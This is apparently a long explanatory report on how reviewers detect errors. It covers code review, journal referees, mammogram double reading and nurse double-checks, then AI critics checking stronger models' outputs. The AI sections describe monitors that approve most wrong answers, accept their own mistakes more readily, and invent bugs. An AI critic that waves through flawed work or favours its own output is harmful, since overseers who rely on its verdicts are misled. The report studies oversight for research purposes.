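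Juniors may differ more in whether they revise a review after objecting. At ICML, after authors had a chance to reply, the volunteers revised their reviews for 34% of papers and the invited reviewers for 47%. A misunderstanding in a first review may therefore be more likely to remain if a junior wrote it. Inexperience doesn't seem to make this inevitable, because the mentored novices revised their reviews for 61% of papers.

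### What an earlier comment does to the next reviewer

Every objection takes time that could have gone to another check. In Hopewell's sample, reviewers asked for additional analyses in 20 papers, while 35 of the 93 papers omitted how the researchers had generated the random sequence. Checking a report for the main items on trial methods from the CONSORT guideline took only 15 to 20 minutes. Hopewell's team, like Chauvin and colleagues, thinks a journal's own staff could do it.

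In code review, an objection might also distract the next reviewer, who can usually see earlier comments. Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli (2020) tested this in *Primers or Reminders?* by asking 85 developers to each review one of two short Java programs. Each program contained two bugs of one kind and one of another. Some developers saw a comment, supposedly from an earlier reviewer, that pointed out one of the two bugs of the same kind. The others saw no comment.

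In the first program, the comment was about a crash that occurs when other code passes in an empty value. Reviewers seldom look for this bug because they assume the other code has already checked the value. In the second, the comment was about an ordinary mistake in handling an unusual case.

| Bug still to be found | With the comment | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| First program: same kind as in the comment | 13 of 21 (62%) | 2 of 17 (12%) |
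| First program: different kind | 14 of 21 (67%) | 14 of 17 (82%) |
| Second program: same kind as in the comment | 10 of 22 (45%) | 8 of 25 (32%) |
| Second program: different kind | 13 of 22 (59%) | 16 of 25 (64%) |

The comment about the neglected bug made reviewers about five times as likely to find another like it. The other differences could all be due to chance. Spadini and colleagues conclude that comments remind reviewers of things they would otherwise overlook, without distracting them from the rest.

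The first half of that conclusion is much better supported than the second. In both programs, developers who saw a comment found the different kind of bug somewhat less often. Across the two programs, 27 of 43 developers (63%) found it with a comment and 30 of 42 (71%) found it without one. With groups this small, the true effect could be anything from a loss of nearly 30 percentage points to a gain of about 10. Some developers also said they missed the empty-value bug because they were concentrating on mistakes in the program's logic.

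Most of the participants had at least three years of professional experience, and the researchers didn't test whether a comment affects junior and senior reviewers differently. All the comments they showed were correct. AI critics sometimes report bugs that don't exist. A false alarm like that, whether from an AI or a newcomer, could send the next reviewer looking for more examples of the bug, and no one has measured how much harm this does.

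## How much a second reviewer adds

Many organizations use more than one reviewer because reviewers make mistakes. A second reviewer takes time and raises false alarms, so they are worth having only if they find errors that the first one missed. Suppose the first reviewer finds 50 out of 100 errors. A strong colleague who also finds 50, only 5 of them new, brings the total to 55. A weaker colleague who finds 20, 10 of them new, brings it to 60.

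### When reviewers miss the same errors

For two people reviewing the same work,

share missed by both = *m*₁ × *m*₂ + covariance

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are their miss rates (one minus the detection rate). The covariance measures how much their misses coincide. It is zero if the second reviewer is just as likely to find an error that the first one missed as an error that the first one found. It is positive if they tend to miss the same errors and negative if they tend to miss different ones. If *r* is the correlation between their misses,

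covariance = *r* × √(*m*₁(1 − *m*₁) × *m*₂(1 − *m*₂))

The table shows what this means for two reviewers who miss 50% and 60% of the errors.

| How their misses are related | Missed by both | Added by the second reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| They find completely different errors | 10% | 40 percentage points |
| Their misses are independent | 30% | 20 points |
| Their misses have a correlation of 0.5 | 42% | 8 points |
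| The second finds only what the first already finds | 50% | Nothing |

The second reviewer catches 40% of the errors in every row, so testing that reviewer alone could not show which row applies.

The same reasoning applies to journal referees. The *BMJ*'s referees found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors planted in the first paper they reviewed, so they missed about 71% on average. If their misses were independent, three referees would together find about 64% of the errors, because all three would miss the same error 0.71³, or 36%, of the time.

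In practice they would probably find fewer, because some errors are hard for everyone. Imagine that five of the nine errors are easy, with each referee having a 50% chance of finding each one, and four are hard, with a 2% chance. The average referee still finds 2.58. But three referees together would find only 51% of the errors. Ten would find 64%, compared with 97% if all nine errors were equally difficult. The referees in this example never talk to each other, and their misses are correlated only because the same errors are hard for all of them. Shared training can also correlate misses, as with doctors who learned from the same textbooks or AI models trained on similar data.

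### Giving readers different perspectives

Software researchers have tried to reduce this overlap with perspective-based reading, in which each reviewer reads a document in a particular role. A reviewer reading as a tester, for instance, writes test cases and looks for anything in the document that makes them hard to write.

*An Internally Replicated Quasi-experimental Comparison of Checklist and Perspective-based Reading* (Laitenberger, El Emam and Harbich, 1999) reports an experiment with 60 professional developers at Bosch Telecom, a German company. The developers reviewed code from the company's own products, into which a colleague had put typical defects. Each developer reviewed one piece of code with a checklist and another from the perspective of either a tester or a code analyst. The researchers paired the developers and counted the defects that at least one member of each pair had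 found. In three runs of the experiment, pairs with different perspectives found about 9, 13 and 15 percentage points more of the defects than pairs with checklists.

This is a sizeable gain, but it may not come from the difference in perspectives. The new method also made people work through the code more actively, so each reviewer may have found more defects individually. Laitenberger and colleagues analysed the pairs' totals but not how much the two members' findings overlapped.

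Regnell, Runeson and Thelin (2000), in *Are the Perspectives Really Different?*, examined how much the defects found by different reviewers overlap. They asked 30 master's students in Sweden to look for defects in a description of what the software for either a cash machine or a parking garage should do. Ten students read as users, ten as designers and ten as testers. On average a student found about a quarter of the known defects, and the three groups did not differ significantly in which defects they found. In the garage document, the students found 24 defects in total, 10 of which were found by all three groups.

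The researchers had only about five readers per perspective for each document, so they could have missed a moderate difference, and other experiments have found less overlap between readers with different perspectives. The students also had similar training and very little industry experience. Asking a student to think like a tester doesn't give that student a tester's knowledge, so the result is weak evidence against combining people who really know different things.

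Regnell and colleagues also summarize earlier experiments on reviewer experience. In one at NASA, with two groups of 12 and 13 professionals, more experienced reviewers did not find defects at a higher rate. In another, with 66 participants at a university, perspective-based reading helped people with little or moderate experience find more defects, but it did not detectably help the most experienced. A structured method may therefore partly make up for inexperience, although both studies were small for this kind of comparison.

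### Estimating how many defects remain

The overlap between reviewers can also help to estimate how many errors nobody has found. The technique, capture–recapture, comes from counting wild animals. Biologists catch and mark some fish, release them, and later see what share of a new catch carries the mark. Software engineers treat a defect that one inspector has found as a marked fish:

estimated number of defects = found by first × found by second / found by both

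In the garage document, the students who read as users together found 19 defects, and those who read as testers found 18. The two groups had 13 defects in common, so the testers found 68% of the defects that the users found. If the testers also found 68% of all the defects, the document contained about 26. The two groups together found 24, which would leave about two undetected.

The document actually contained 30 known defects, so six remained. The estimate was too low because the method assumes that the two groups miss defects independently, and they didn't. The defects that both groups found were mostly easy, which made the testers seem more thorough than they were. The six remaining defects also escaped the students who read as designers. If about 15 people had each had an independent one-in-four chance of finding each defect, probably none would have escaped them all.

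A large overlap is therefore less reassuring than it looks, since two reviewers with the same blind spot will agree about nearly everything. The estimate can also be too high if one reviewer corrects errors before the next sees them, which makes the overlap artificially small. This may have happened on the British surgical ward.

### Two readers for one mammogram

In Britain's breast screening programme, two readers examine each mammogram. Some are radiographers, who trained to take X-ray images and then to interpret them but are not doctors. What a second reader achieves depends partly on what happens when the two disagree. The radiologists in the American study of planted mammograms missed 30% of cancers in ordinary work and had a false alarm rate of 20%. If several readers like these made independent mistakes, the results would be:

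| Rule for calling a woman back | Cancers missed | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| One reader decides | 30% | 20% |
| Either of two readers sees a problem | 9% | 36% |
| Both readers see a problem | 51% | 4% |
| A third reader decides when two disagree | 22% | 10% |

Calling women back whenever either reader is worried catches the most cancers but nearly doubles the false alarms. Having a third reader settle disagreements catches fewer cancers than using a single reader, but also causes fewer false alarms.

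If two radiologists each miss 30% of cancers and their misses are independent, together they will miss only 9%. Real readers won't do this well, because a faint tumour is hard for all of them to see. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, together they will miss about 20%. A radiographer who misses 40%, but independently of the first radiologist, would be a better partner, because that pair would miss only 12%. These figures are illustrative, but they show how a less accurate reader with different training could be more useful than a second specialist. A screening programme can check whether this is true of its own staff by comparing which cancers each person misses, which overall detection rates don't show.

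### Two nurses for one dose

Many hospitals require two nurses to check certain drugs before giving them, especially drugs for children and high-risk drugs such as opioids. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama, Maddox and colleagues, 2019) reviews the evidence on whether this works. It covers 13 studies, only three of them good. One of the three linked double-checking to fewer errors, one found no significant effect, and one reported only how often nurses followed the rule. None of the 13 measured harm to patients.

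The largest trial in the review covered 129,234 doses at an Australian geriatric unit, where wards switched between one nurse and two. The error rate was 2.1 per 1,000 doses with two nurses and 3.0 with one. But the researchers relied partly on incident reports, which miss most errors. Errors also became rarer on every ward during the study, regardless of method.

In *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check*, Douglass, Elder and Watson (2018) planted errors instead. They randomly assigned 43 pairs of emergency and intensive care nurses to single-check or double-check a drug for a simulated patient. Koyama and colleagues report that 54% of the single-checking pairs and 100% of the double-checking pairs detected the wrong drug. For a wrong dose, the figures were 9% and 33%. The second nurse seemed to help, but two thirds of the double-checking pairs still missed the wrong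 dose.

If one nurse has a 9% chance of finding an error, two nurses checking independently should have a 17% chance, but 33% of these pairs found it. The trial was so small that chance could explain the difference. The groups also gave different drugs, insulin in the double-checking group and midazolam, a sedative, in the single-checking group. Nurses may be more careful with insulin whatever the checking rule.

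### How a second check can copy the first

Westbrook (2026) argues in *Outdated, overused and ineffective* that hospitals should require double checks for fewer drugs. Westbrook, who also led the Sydney audit of prescribing errors, bases this largely on two studies of children's hospitals. In one, observers watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses on nine wards in Sydney. For 3,563 of the doses, hospital policy required two nurses to check independently, without telling each other what to expect. They did this for 36 doses (1%). For 3,296 (93%), one nurse gave the other some of the details beforehand, and for the remaining 231 they skipped the second check or left it incomplete.

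There were 72 errors per 100 doses with a complete double check and 71 without one. The rates are high because the researchers counted any departure from the order, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy. Most such errors do no harm. The comparison was not randomized, and nurses may have skipped the check when a dose was simple. After adjusting for other differences, the researchers still found no significant benefit, though a moderate one remains possible.

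Sharing the details could make the second check useless. Suppose a nurse misreads an order for 0.3 ml as 3 ml, draws up 3 ml and asks a colleague to confirm that the syringe contains 3 ml. The colleague correctly says yes. The colleague has checked the amount in the syringe but not how the order was read, so both nurses miss the error. In the formula, the covariance is as large as it can be for this kind of mistake. To catch the error, the colleague would have had to read the order and work out the dose before seeing the syringe or hearing the number.

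Two nurses may miss an error even when they check the faulty step together. *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* describes 29 errors in ordering or preparing drugs that reached the simulated patient, although nurses could have caught them at the double check. In 14 of these cases, the nurses checked the faulty step and neither recognized the error.

A difference in seniority can also make a second check ineffective. Koyama and colleagues note that a junior nurse may not correct a more senior one, and that this happened during one of the simulations they reviewed. If the junior nurse notices an error but signs anyway, the error goes uncorrected and the second signature makes the dose look safer than it is.

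### When each nurse relies on the other

Two people can also make a check worse by each trying less hard, which psychologists call social loafing. Suppose a nurse working alone finds 70% of errors. If two nurses each find only 45% because they count on each other, together they will find about 70%, the same as one nurse working alone, even if their misses are independent.

Westbrook's team tested this with 82 nurses from two children's hospitals. Pairs of nurses prepared drugs in two-hour simulations, sometimes with a single check and sometimes with an independent double check. The researchers had planted errors, with 640 opportunities to find one. The last column below shows what two nurses would have achieved if each had done as well as a single nurse and their misses had been independent.

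| Nurses | Found with a single check | Found with a double check | Expected from two independent checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 66% | 78% | 89% |
| Less than five years' experience | 73% | 67% | 93% |
| Five years or more | 63% | 83% | 86% |

Less experienced nurses did better than experienced ones when they checked alone, but a double check did not help them. The apparent fall from 73% to 67% could be chance. If it is real, the nurses must have found fewer errors themselves, because a second checker who only found the same errors would leave the total unchanged. The researchers did find that less experienced nurses detected 26% more errors when checking alone than when they were the first of two checkers.

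Experienced nurses came close to what two independent checks should achieve. The trial can't show why they differed from the others, but they may be more used to feeling responsible for a dose, or less inclined to assume that a colleague will catch what they miss.

In the article, Westbrook writes that nurses were 10% less likely to detect errors in pairs than alone. This seems to describe the first nurse in each pair, because the pairs together found more errors than single nurses did. The trial therefore supports a narrower conclusion than the article's title suggests, which is that a truly independent double check can work, at least for experienced nurses. But it took about five minutes longer for each set of drugs, and nurses said it was not feasible on a busy ward. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, reviewed 14 studies and found similar obstacles,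 including interruptions, crowded medication rooms and having no colleague free.

### Choosing when to ask for a second check

At the Sydney hospital, a second check took an average of 6.4 minutes, which added up to about 133 hours of nurses' time a day across all the wards. Hospitals might get more from this time by requiring fewer checks and doing them properly. A double check was optional for 1,577 of the observed doses, and nurses chose to do one for 416. The double-checked doses had 29 errors per 100, compared with 37 per 100 for the others, and the difference remained significant after adjustment. Nurses with less than two years' experience were more likely to ask for a check.

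A nurse who asks a colleague to check a doubtful dose directs attention to where it is most needed, and the colleague knows there is a real question to answer. But the nurses who asked may also have been more careful in general, or less busy at the time, so the second check may not account for all of the benefit. Checking only on request also can't catch a mistake when the first nurse feels sure of the dose.

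One American children's intensive care unit stopped requiring double checks for high-risk drugs. Westbrook reports that errors, deaths and lengths of stay did not increase over 40 months and 4,417 patients. This is only moderately reassuring, because the unit counted only reported errors, and few errors in giving drugs lead to a death or a longer stay. Bradford Teaching Hospitals' *Safe Administration of Medicines Intervention (SAM-I)* (June 2026) sets out a plan to test whether British hospitals can feasibly withdraw unnecessary double checks.

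## Weaker AI models checking stronger ones

Language models now write more proofs, programs and answers than people have time to read, so developers often use one model (the AI critic) to check the output of another (the generator). The critic may be weaker than the generator because small models are cheaper to run, or because nobody has a model stronger than the generator. Training, experience and specialist knowledge are hard to tell apart in a model, so researchers usually rank models by how many problems each one solves on its own.

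An AI critic has no career to protect, and its instructions require it to give a verdict. Tests of AI critics therefore mostly measure whether they detect errors, which is the first step toward correcting them.

### How researchers test an AI critic

In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models, each as both generator and critic. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4o and 14 open models of very different sizes. The 4,444 problems covered mathematics, general knowledge and verbal reasoning, and all had known answers. Each model attempted every problem 64 times, and the researchers kept eight of those attempts for the critics to judge, four right and four wrong where possible.

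The critic receives the problem and one attempt at it, but not the correct answer. It writes out its reasoning and ends with a verdict of "correct" or "incorrect", which Zhou and colleagues compare with the truth. They report the detection rate and one minus the false alarm rate, and average the two into a "balanced accuracy", which is 50% for a critic that guesses.

This design avoids some of the problems in studies of people. The reference standard is exact, and there are enough right and wrong answers to measure both rates. Half the answers are wrong, as in the test session with mammograms, but the critic judges each answer separately, so it can't become more alert after seeing many errors. The main weakness is that the researchers score only the final answer, so if a generator reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning and the critic objects, they count the objection as a false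 alarm.

### Stronger generators make mistakes that are harder to detect

Qwen2.5-72B, used as a critic, detected 68% of the wrong mathematics answers from a weak generator, Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those from a stronger one, Qwen3-32B. The researchers compared the generators on problems that every generator had got wrong at least once, so the stronger generator's mistakes did not simply come from harder problems.

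Alibaba makes both Qwen models, and they may have similar blind spots, which could explain part of this drop. But detection also fell as generators got stronger in the other two subjects and with nearly all the other critics, so similarity between the two models can't explain the whole pattern.

Zhou and colleagues think the cause is the kind of mistake each generator makes. A weak generator's solution often contradicts itself, which a critic can notice without understanding the problem well. A strong generator may overlook a case early on and then reason consistently from there. When the researchers had another model look for surface slips, it found fewer in the stronger generators' solutions.

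This can cancel much of the benefit of using a better generator. Suppose a weak generator gets 50 of 100 answers right and a strong one gets 80. The table uses the two measured detection rates, with invented false alarm rates of 10% for the weak generator's answers and 5% for the strong one's.

| | Weak generator | Strong generator |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers before the check | 50 | 20 |
| Wrong answers that the critic accepts | 16 | 17 |
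| Right answers that the critic accepts | 45 | 76 |
| Share of accepted answers that are right | 74% | 82% |

The strong generator makes 30 fewer mistakes than the weak one, but the critic misses about as many from each. Checking raises the share of right answers by 24 percentage points for the weak generator and by 2 points for the strong one.

Zhou and colleagues found a similar effect in practice. On 181 fairly easy mathematics problems, Gemma2-27B's accuracy was 10.3 percentage points higher than that of the smaller Gemma2-9B. After the researchers discarded the answers that GPT-4o rejected, the gap was 2.5 points. When the model producing the answers was strong, replacing a small checking model (Qwen2.5-7B) with GPT-4o made little difference, because neither could raise accuracy by more than about 10 points.

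Critics wrongly rejected more correct answers on hard problems, but their detection rates showed no consistent trend as difficulty increased. They often solved the problem themselves and compared the results, and on hard problems 39% of the false alarms involved a mistake in the critic's own solution.

Models that were better at solving problems were generally better critics. On problems of medium difficulty, critics' balanced accuracy rose steadily with their problem-solving ability. But on hard mathematics problems it levelled off at about 65%, and on hard verbal reasoning problems the critics did worse than chance.

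All these models date from 2024 and 2025, and current ones are much stronger, so the percentages are out of date. The pattern may well still hold, since it also appeared with models trained to reason at length and with a much larger open model, Qwen3-235B. But a comparison of models from one period can't show whether critics have since improved as fast as generators.

### Weak critics approve almost everything

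In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested critics on harder material, and the results show how a weak critic fails. They gave 80 recent mathematics olympiad problems to three of the best models of the time, OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. Most problems asked for a proof or another open-ended answer, so a critic could not just compare final answers. Fifty-two annotators, most with a graduate degree in mathematics or a related field, graded the 1,860 steps in 200 solutions. Grading a solution took 90 minutes on average, and each grading then went through three rounds of review.

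The annotators marked 780 steps as wrong, including otherwise valid steps that relied on an earlier mistake. A critic that overlooks one mistake can therefore miss several wrong steps in a row, which makes the detection rate per step a harsher measure than a count of separate mistakes.

The researchers then tested 29 critics. The table converts the results for eight of them. A solution counts as flawed if any step is wrong, and as flagged if the critic objects to any step.

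| Critic | Steps: detection / false alarms | Whole solutions: detection / false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% / 6% | 94% / 14% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% / 12% | 91% / 19% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 62% / 5% | 80% / 12% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% / 3% | 59% / 2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 15% / 3% | 32% / 10% |
| GPT-4.1 | 14% / 2% | 20% / 2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 10% / 2% | 16% / 2% |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 25% / 48% | 96% / 82% |

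The detection rate fell sharply from GPT-5 to Llama-3.3-70B while the false alarm rate stayed low, because the weaker critics marked nearly every step as correct. Qwen2.5-72B detected 15% of the wrong steps. In Zhou's experiment, it detected a similar share of Qwen3-32B's wrong answers (17%), although that experiment counted answers rather than steps.

Chauvin and colleagues' novice referees found most of the gaps in trial reports but also flagged many adequate items, so only about 60% of their flags were right. Llama-3.3-70B did the opposite, raising few false alarms but missing many errors. It flagged about 96 steps, and 79 of those flags (82%) were right, so its objections deserve attention. But its approval is almost worthless, because 40% of the steps it approved were wrong, compared with 42% of all steps. For GPT-5, 14% of approved steps were wrong.

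The novices had a checklist that told them what to look for, but the AI critics had to find the fault in a proof themselves, so this contrast doesn't show that people object too much and models too little. The AI critics' task was closer to that of the *BMJ*'s referees, who missed most of the planted errors.

Some AI critics flag too many sound solutions. Skywork-PRM-7B, a process reward model that scores each step instead of writing a critique, flagged 96% of the flawed solutions and 82% of the sound ones. Its high detection rate is therefore little evidence that it can distinguish flawed solutions from sound ones, as with the novices' flags on the reporting of harms.

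Noticing that a solution is flawed is also easier than locating the mistake. When the researchers asked for the first wrong step, GPT-5 identified it in 63% of the flawed solutions, Claude Sonnet 4 in 26% and Llama-3.3-70B in 1%. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did better when they judged every step and the researchers used those judgments to find the first mistake. An expert who receives only a general objection has to search the whole proof, and may wrongly conclude that it is correct.

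Longer reasoning helped too. The researchers combined detection and false alarms into one score, on which a critic that guesses gets 50 and a perfect critic gets 100. The small model gpt-oss-20B scored 60 when it reasoned briefly and 71 when it reasoned at length. Taking a majority vote of up to 16 brief attempts hardly improved the score. Pandit and colleagues suggest that a critic has to work through a proof in order, and that several brief attempts can't replace this. The brief attempts probably also missed many of the same mistakes.

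When the three generators checked their own solutions, they judged a larger share of steps correctly than they had originally got right. Pandit and colleagues infer that a critic may not need to be as powerful as the generator. But this result is very easy to achieve, because a critic that approved every step would match the generator's share, and a few valid objections are enough to exceed it. Across all 200 solutions, Llama-3.3-70B missed nine tenths of the wrong steps but still judged 61% of steps correctly, compared with 58% for approving everything.

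### Missing premises

Pandit and colleagues examined some of the mistakes that a mid-sized critic, Seed-OSS-36B, accepted. In one solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro stated a general claim but proved it for only one value. In another, Claude Sonnet 4 divided a proof into cases and left one out. The critic had to detect an omission in both solutions, as with the missing checks in program code.

*Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) compared how well people and models detect such omissions. The researchers used 400 moral scenarios, each with an image, a short text and a model's explanation of whether the behaviour was acceptable. They left some explanations intact, and in the others they removed an important premise, added a contradiction or invented a detail. They asked each of 800 people about one explanation and gave the same task to six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet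 4.6.

| Planted error | Detected by people | Detected by the six models |
|---|---|---|
| Missing premise | 39% | 30–68% |
| Contradiction | 69% | 70–94% |
| Invented detail | 66% | 50–88% |

People also flagged 15.5% of the intact explanations. The results for missing premises may be somewhat too pessimistic, because a reader can reasonably accept an explanation that leaves out something obvious. But the researchers found that omissions were the most common error in model-written explanations with no planted mistakes, so critics will often encounter them.

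Running the check five times on each of 50 explanations with a missing premise did not solve the problem. A single run detected 28% of the omissions on average, and all five together detected 42%. They would have detected 81% if they had missed omissions independently, so repeated runs of the same model often miss the same omissions.

Changing the question made a bigger difference:

| Instruction to the model | Detection of missing premises | False alarm rate |
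|---|---|---|
| General question about errors | 31% | 20% |
| List of the kinds of error to look for | 79% | 20% |
| Specific request to look for omissions | 90% | 50% |

The list more than doubled the detection rate without adding false alarms, so it made the model better at telling flawed explanations from sound ones. The experiments on security flaws in code could not show this for human reviewers, because every program in them had a flaw. With the more specific request, the model detected another 11% of the omissions but wrongly flagged half of the intact explanations, so the request mostly made it object more often.

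People got only a general question, and the paper is inconsistent about which question the models got in the main test. The models' advantage over people may therefore come partly from a more helpful question.

### Confident wording

Park's team also varied how confident the explanations sounded, using words such as "perhaps" in some and "definitely" in others. People flagged an error in 50% of the hesitant explanations, 47% of the neutral ones and 41% of the confident ones. These averages seem to include the intact explanations, so fewer false alarms could account for part of the drop. After the researchers adjusted for the type of error, people still flagged fewer confident explanations, while their agreement with the verdict and their trust in the model hardly changed.

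This effect is more troublesome than a junior doctor's deference to a consultant, because a consultant's confidence at least comes with years of training, while a language model can sound certain whether or not it is right. But Park and colleagues tested tone only on people, so their experiment can't show whether an AI critic also objects less to an answer that sounds confident or supposedly comes from an expert.

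An AI critic might defer in a simpler way, by accepting an answer because it has seen that answer. If so, hiding the answer and asking the critic to solve the problem itself should help. *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with questions about medical images. When the models answered the questions again without seeing the original wrong answers, 79% of the new answers were the same as the original error or compatible with it. Deference to a proposed answer therefore can't be the main reason these models accepted so many mistakes.

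### A model's own mistakes

Jin and colleagues tested six small open models on five collections of medical images and questions. Each model answered the questions and then judged its own answers in a fresh session. On average, the models caught 29% of their wrong answers and accepted the other 71%, which the paper calls a false positive rate. In 27 of the 30 combinations of model and collection, the model was more likely to accept a wrong answer than to reject a right one.

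To test whether these models simply approve of most answers, regardless of the source, the researchers had every model judge wrong answers from all six, without identifying which model had produced each one. After adjusting for how lenient each critic was and how convincing each generator's mistakes were, they found that all six models were more likely to accept their own wrong answers than the other models' wrong answers, with odds ratios from 2.3 to 8.5.

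An odds ratio of 8.5 means that the odds of a critic accepting a wrong answer are 8.5 times as high when the answer is its own, not that it accepts 8.5 times as many. Suppose a critic accepts 60% of other models' wrong answers and detects 40%. With an odds ratio of 2.3, it would accept 78% of its own wrong answers and detect 22%. With an odds ratio of 8.5, it would accept 93% and detect 7%.

Using such verdicts as feedback can make an error permanent. When the models had five rounds to check and revise their answers, they corrected only 1.5% to 5.9% of the initially wrong answers, depending on the collection. Between 67% and 96% of the initially wrong answers were still wrong at the end, and the model had approved them.

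These are poor conditions for any critic. The models were small, and their verdicts were wrong almost half the time. In an additional comparison, five of the models accepted wrong answers about everyday images less often than wrong answers about medical ones, by 22 to 34 percentage points. The exact odds ratios may therefore not apply to larger models or to text.

The results for the stronger models in *Hard2Verify* are more mixed. Gemini 2.5 Pro detected a smaller share of the wrong steps in its own solutions than in any other model's, which fits Jin's result. But GPT-5 also did worst on Gemini's solutions, not its own, so Gemini's mistakes may have been harder for any critic to detect.

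Two different models' errors may not be independent. Zhou and colleagues cite a finding by Lu and colleagues that critics are particularly effective on answers from a different family of models. So using a critic from a different family probably helps, but the result doesn't show how many errors the families still share. To choose between a weaker critic from another family and a stronger one from the same family as the generator, a developer would have to compare which errors each one misses, as a screening programme would with its readers.

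### Judging research proposals

Unlike mathematics problems, much expert work has no correct answer. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tested whether models can judge proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored them from 1 to 5. The researchers first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

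The final test contains 92 pairs of proposals. In each pair, the same researcher scored both proposals, was strongly confident in the scores, and rated one at least two points higher than the other. The model has to pick the higher-rated one. Since it must always choose one, there are no separate detection and false alarm rates, and guessing gives a score of 50%.

Other researchers agreed with the preferences an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, scored 60%, and the lowest scored about 41%. With only 92 pairs of proposals, a model that guesses would typically score within about 10 points of 50%. Fable 5 was barely outside that range, and every other model was within it. The scores are even less certain because many pairs share a proposal.

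Some of the models' errors had identifiable causes. Swapping the order of the two proposals changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also put too much weight on how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it, despite instructions not to. Hiding the question raised their accuracy by 17 points, but only 18 pairs were suitable for this comparison. More reasoning helped Fable 5, which scored 48% at its lowest effort setting, but did not consistently help the other models tested this way.

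The human benchmark is weaker than it looks. Before the discussions, researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time, hardly more than chance, so one researcher's opinion would be a poor guide to another's on ordinary pairs of proposals. Agreement reached 68% among strongly confident judgements made after discussion, and it was higher still when a large difference in scores was also required. The 77% therefore applies to unusually clear cases. Anthropic explains in its summary of the work that it looked for cases where people agree because there is no better standard for a task like this.

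Both sides may also have had too little time. A reader of the post about *TASTE* on the discussion forum LessWrong estimated that researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including the discussion. The reader also noted that Fable 5 wrote little reasoning and could not search the web. In the discussions, 17% of disagreements came from someone misreading the proposal and 9% from someone not knowing about earlier work. More time might have prevented many of these disagreements.

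Newer models did not necessarily do better. Claude Opus 5 came out after Fable 5, but its score was within the range of chance. This suggests that using a stronger model as the critic isn't enough on its own to bring the criticism closer to expert opinion. The test doesn't show how well weak critics check a strong generator, since many of the critics are newer than the model that wrote the proposals.

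Larger tests have the same problem with the reference standard. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,099 research proposals reconstructed from papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, and labelled with the soundness scores that reviewers gave the papers. If the reviewers overlooked a serious flaw, a critic that finds it will appear wrong.

Results look very different when experiments rather than opinions settle who is right. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave 20 models and 24 human experts open-ended AI research problems. Each model decided which experiments to run, while a separate AI agent wrote the code and reported the results. To reach the same score, the best human expert needed 2.3 times as much computing for experiments as the best model, Claude Opus 5.5 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37).

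So current models can show good research judgement in at least some settings, and their low scores on *TASTE* may partly reflect disagreement among the people who set the standard. But choosing one's own experiments is in one respect easier than criticizing someone else's plan, because a model in *TasteVal* could try an idea, see it fail and change course, whereas the critic of a proposal has to foresee the failure.

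## Pairing AI critics with people, tests and other critics

An AI critic that misses many errors on its own may still be useful alongside a person, other critics or a program that can run the code. Researchers have tried each combination, and some help much less than the performance of each part alone would suggest.

### A person who filters the critic's comments

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, describe how OpenAI trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that criticizes code written by ChatGPT. Contractors added subtle bugs to ChatGPT's code and described each one, so that they could judge whether a critique had caught it. OpenAI used their ratings to train the critic. Contractors with a median of five years' experience in Python also reviewed code, typically for about 50 minutes per review, and CriticGPT caught substantially more of the planted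 bugs than they did. On code with mistakes that ChatGPT had made itself, raters preferred the model's critique to a person's 63% of the time.

However, the critic invented more bugs than the contractors and raised more trivial complaints. In another condition, contractors started from the critic's comments, which they could delete, edit or add to. These teams caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and invented fewer. The contractors helped mainly by removing false alarms, and they added their own comments less often than they kept or deleted the critic's.

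OpenAI also ran the critic on answers that a contractor had rated flawless, most of which did not involve code. When the critic flagged a problem, a person reviewed the answer along with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the person found a problem that substantially lowered the rating. When a second contractor rated flawless answers without a critique, only 6% got a similarly low rating. The comparison favours the critic because the 24% figure covers only answers it had flagged. Some people may also have accepted criticisms they could not check.

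CriticGPT reviewed short pieces of code without access to the rest of the program. In 2025 OpenAI trained a reviewer that can read a whole repository and run the code. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, report that these abilities helped GPT-5 catch more critical issues and raise fewer false alarms. Because developers stop using a tool that wastes their time, they then trained the reviewer to comment only when it had good grounds, even though it would miss more bugs. Like the physician deciding whether to recheck a queried order, they weigh a comment's likely benefit against the effort of checking it, but they also count the harm a false alarm does.

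Authors at OpenAI change their code in response to 52.7% of the AI reviewer's comments. The figure is 46% for changes written entirely by OpenAI's coding agent, and the reviewer also found a smaller share of the known bugs in that code. The reviewer and the agent use the same underlying model, so they may miss the same errors.

Newer models find many bugs people miss. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, collected 1,000 changes to open-source programs, each with a bug that people had eventually identified. Human reviewers had caught 500 of the bugs before the change joined the shared code and missed the other 500. The best AI reviewer, Claude Opus 5, identified 79.6% of the bugs people had caught and 64.2% of those they had missed, counting only the five comments it ranked highest. Together, the people and the AI found 821 of the 1,000 bugs,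 compared with about 860 if their misses had been independent. A weaker model, GPT-5.6 Luna, identified 47.8% of the bugs people had missed, at about a fifth of the cost.

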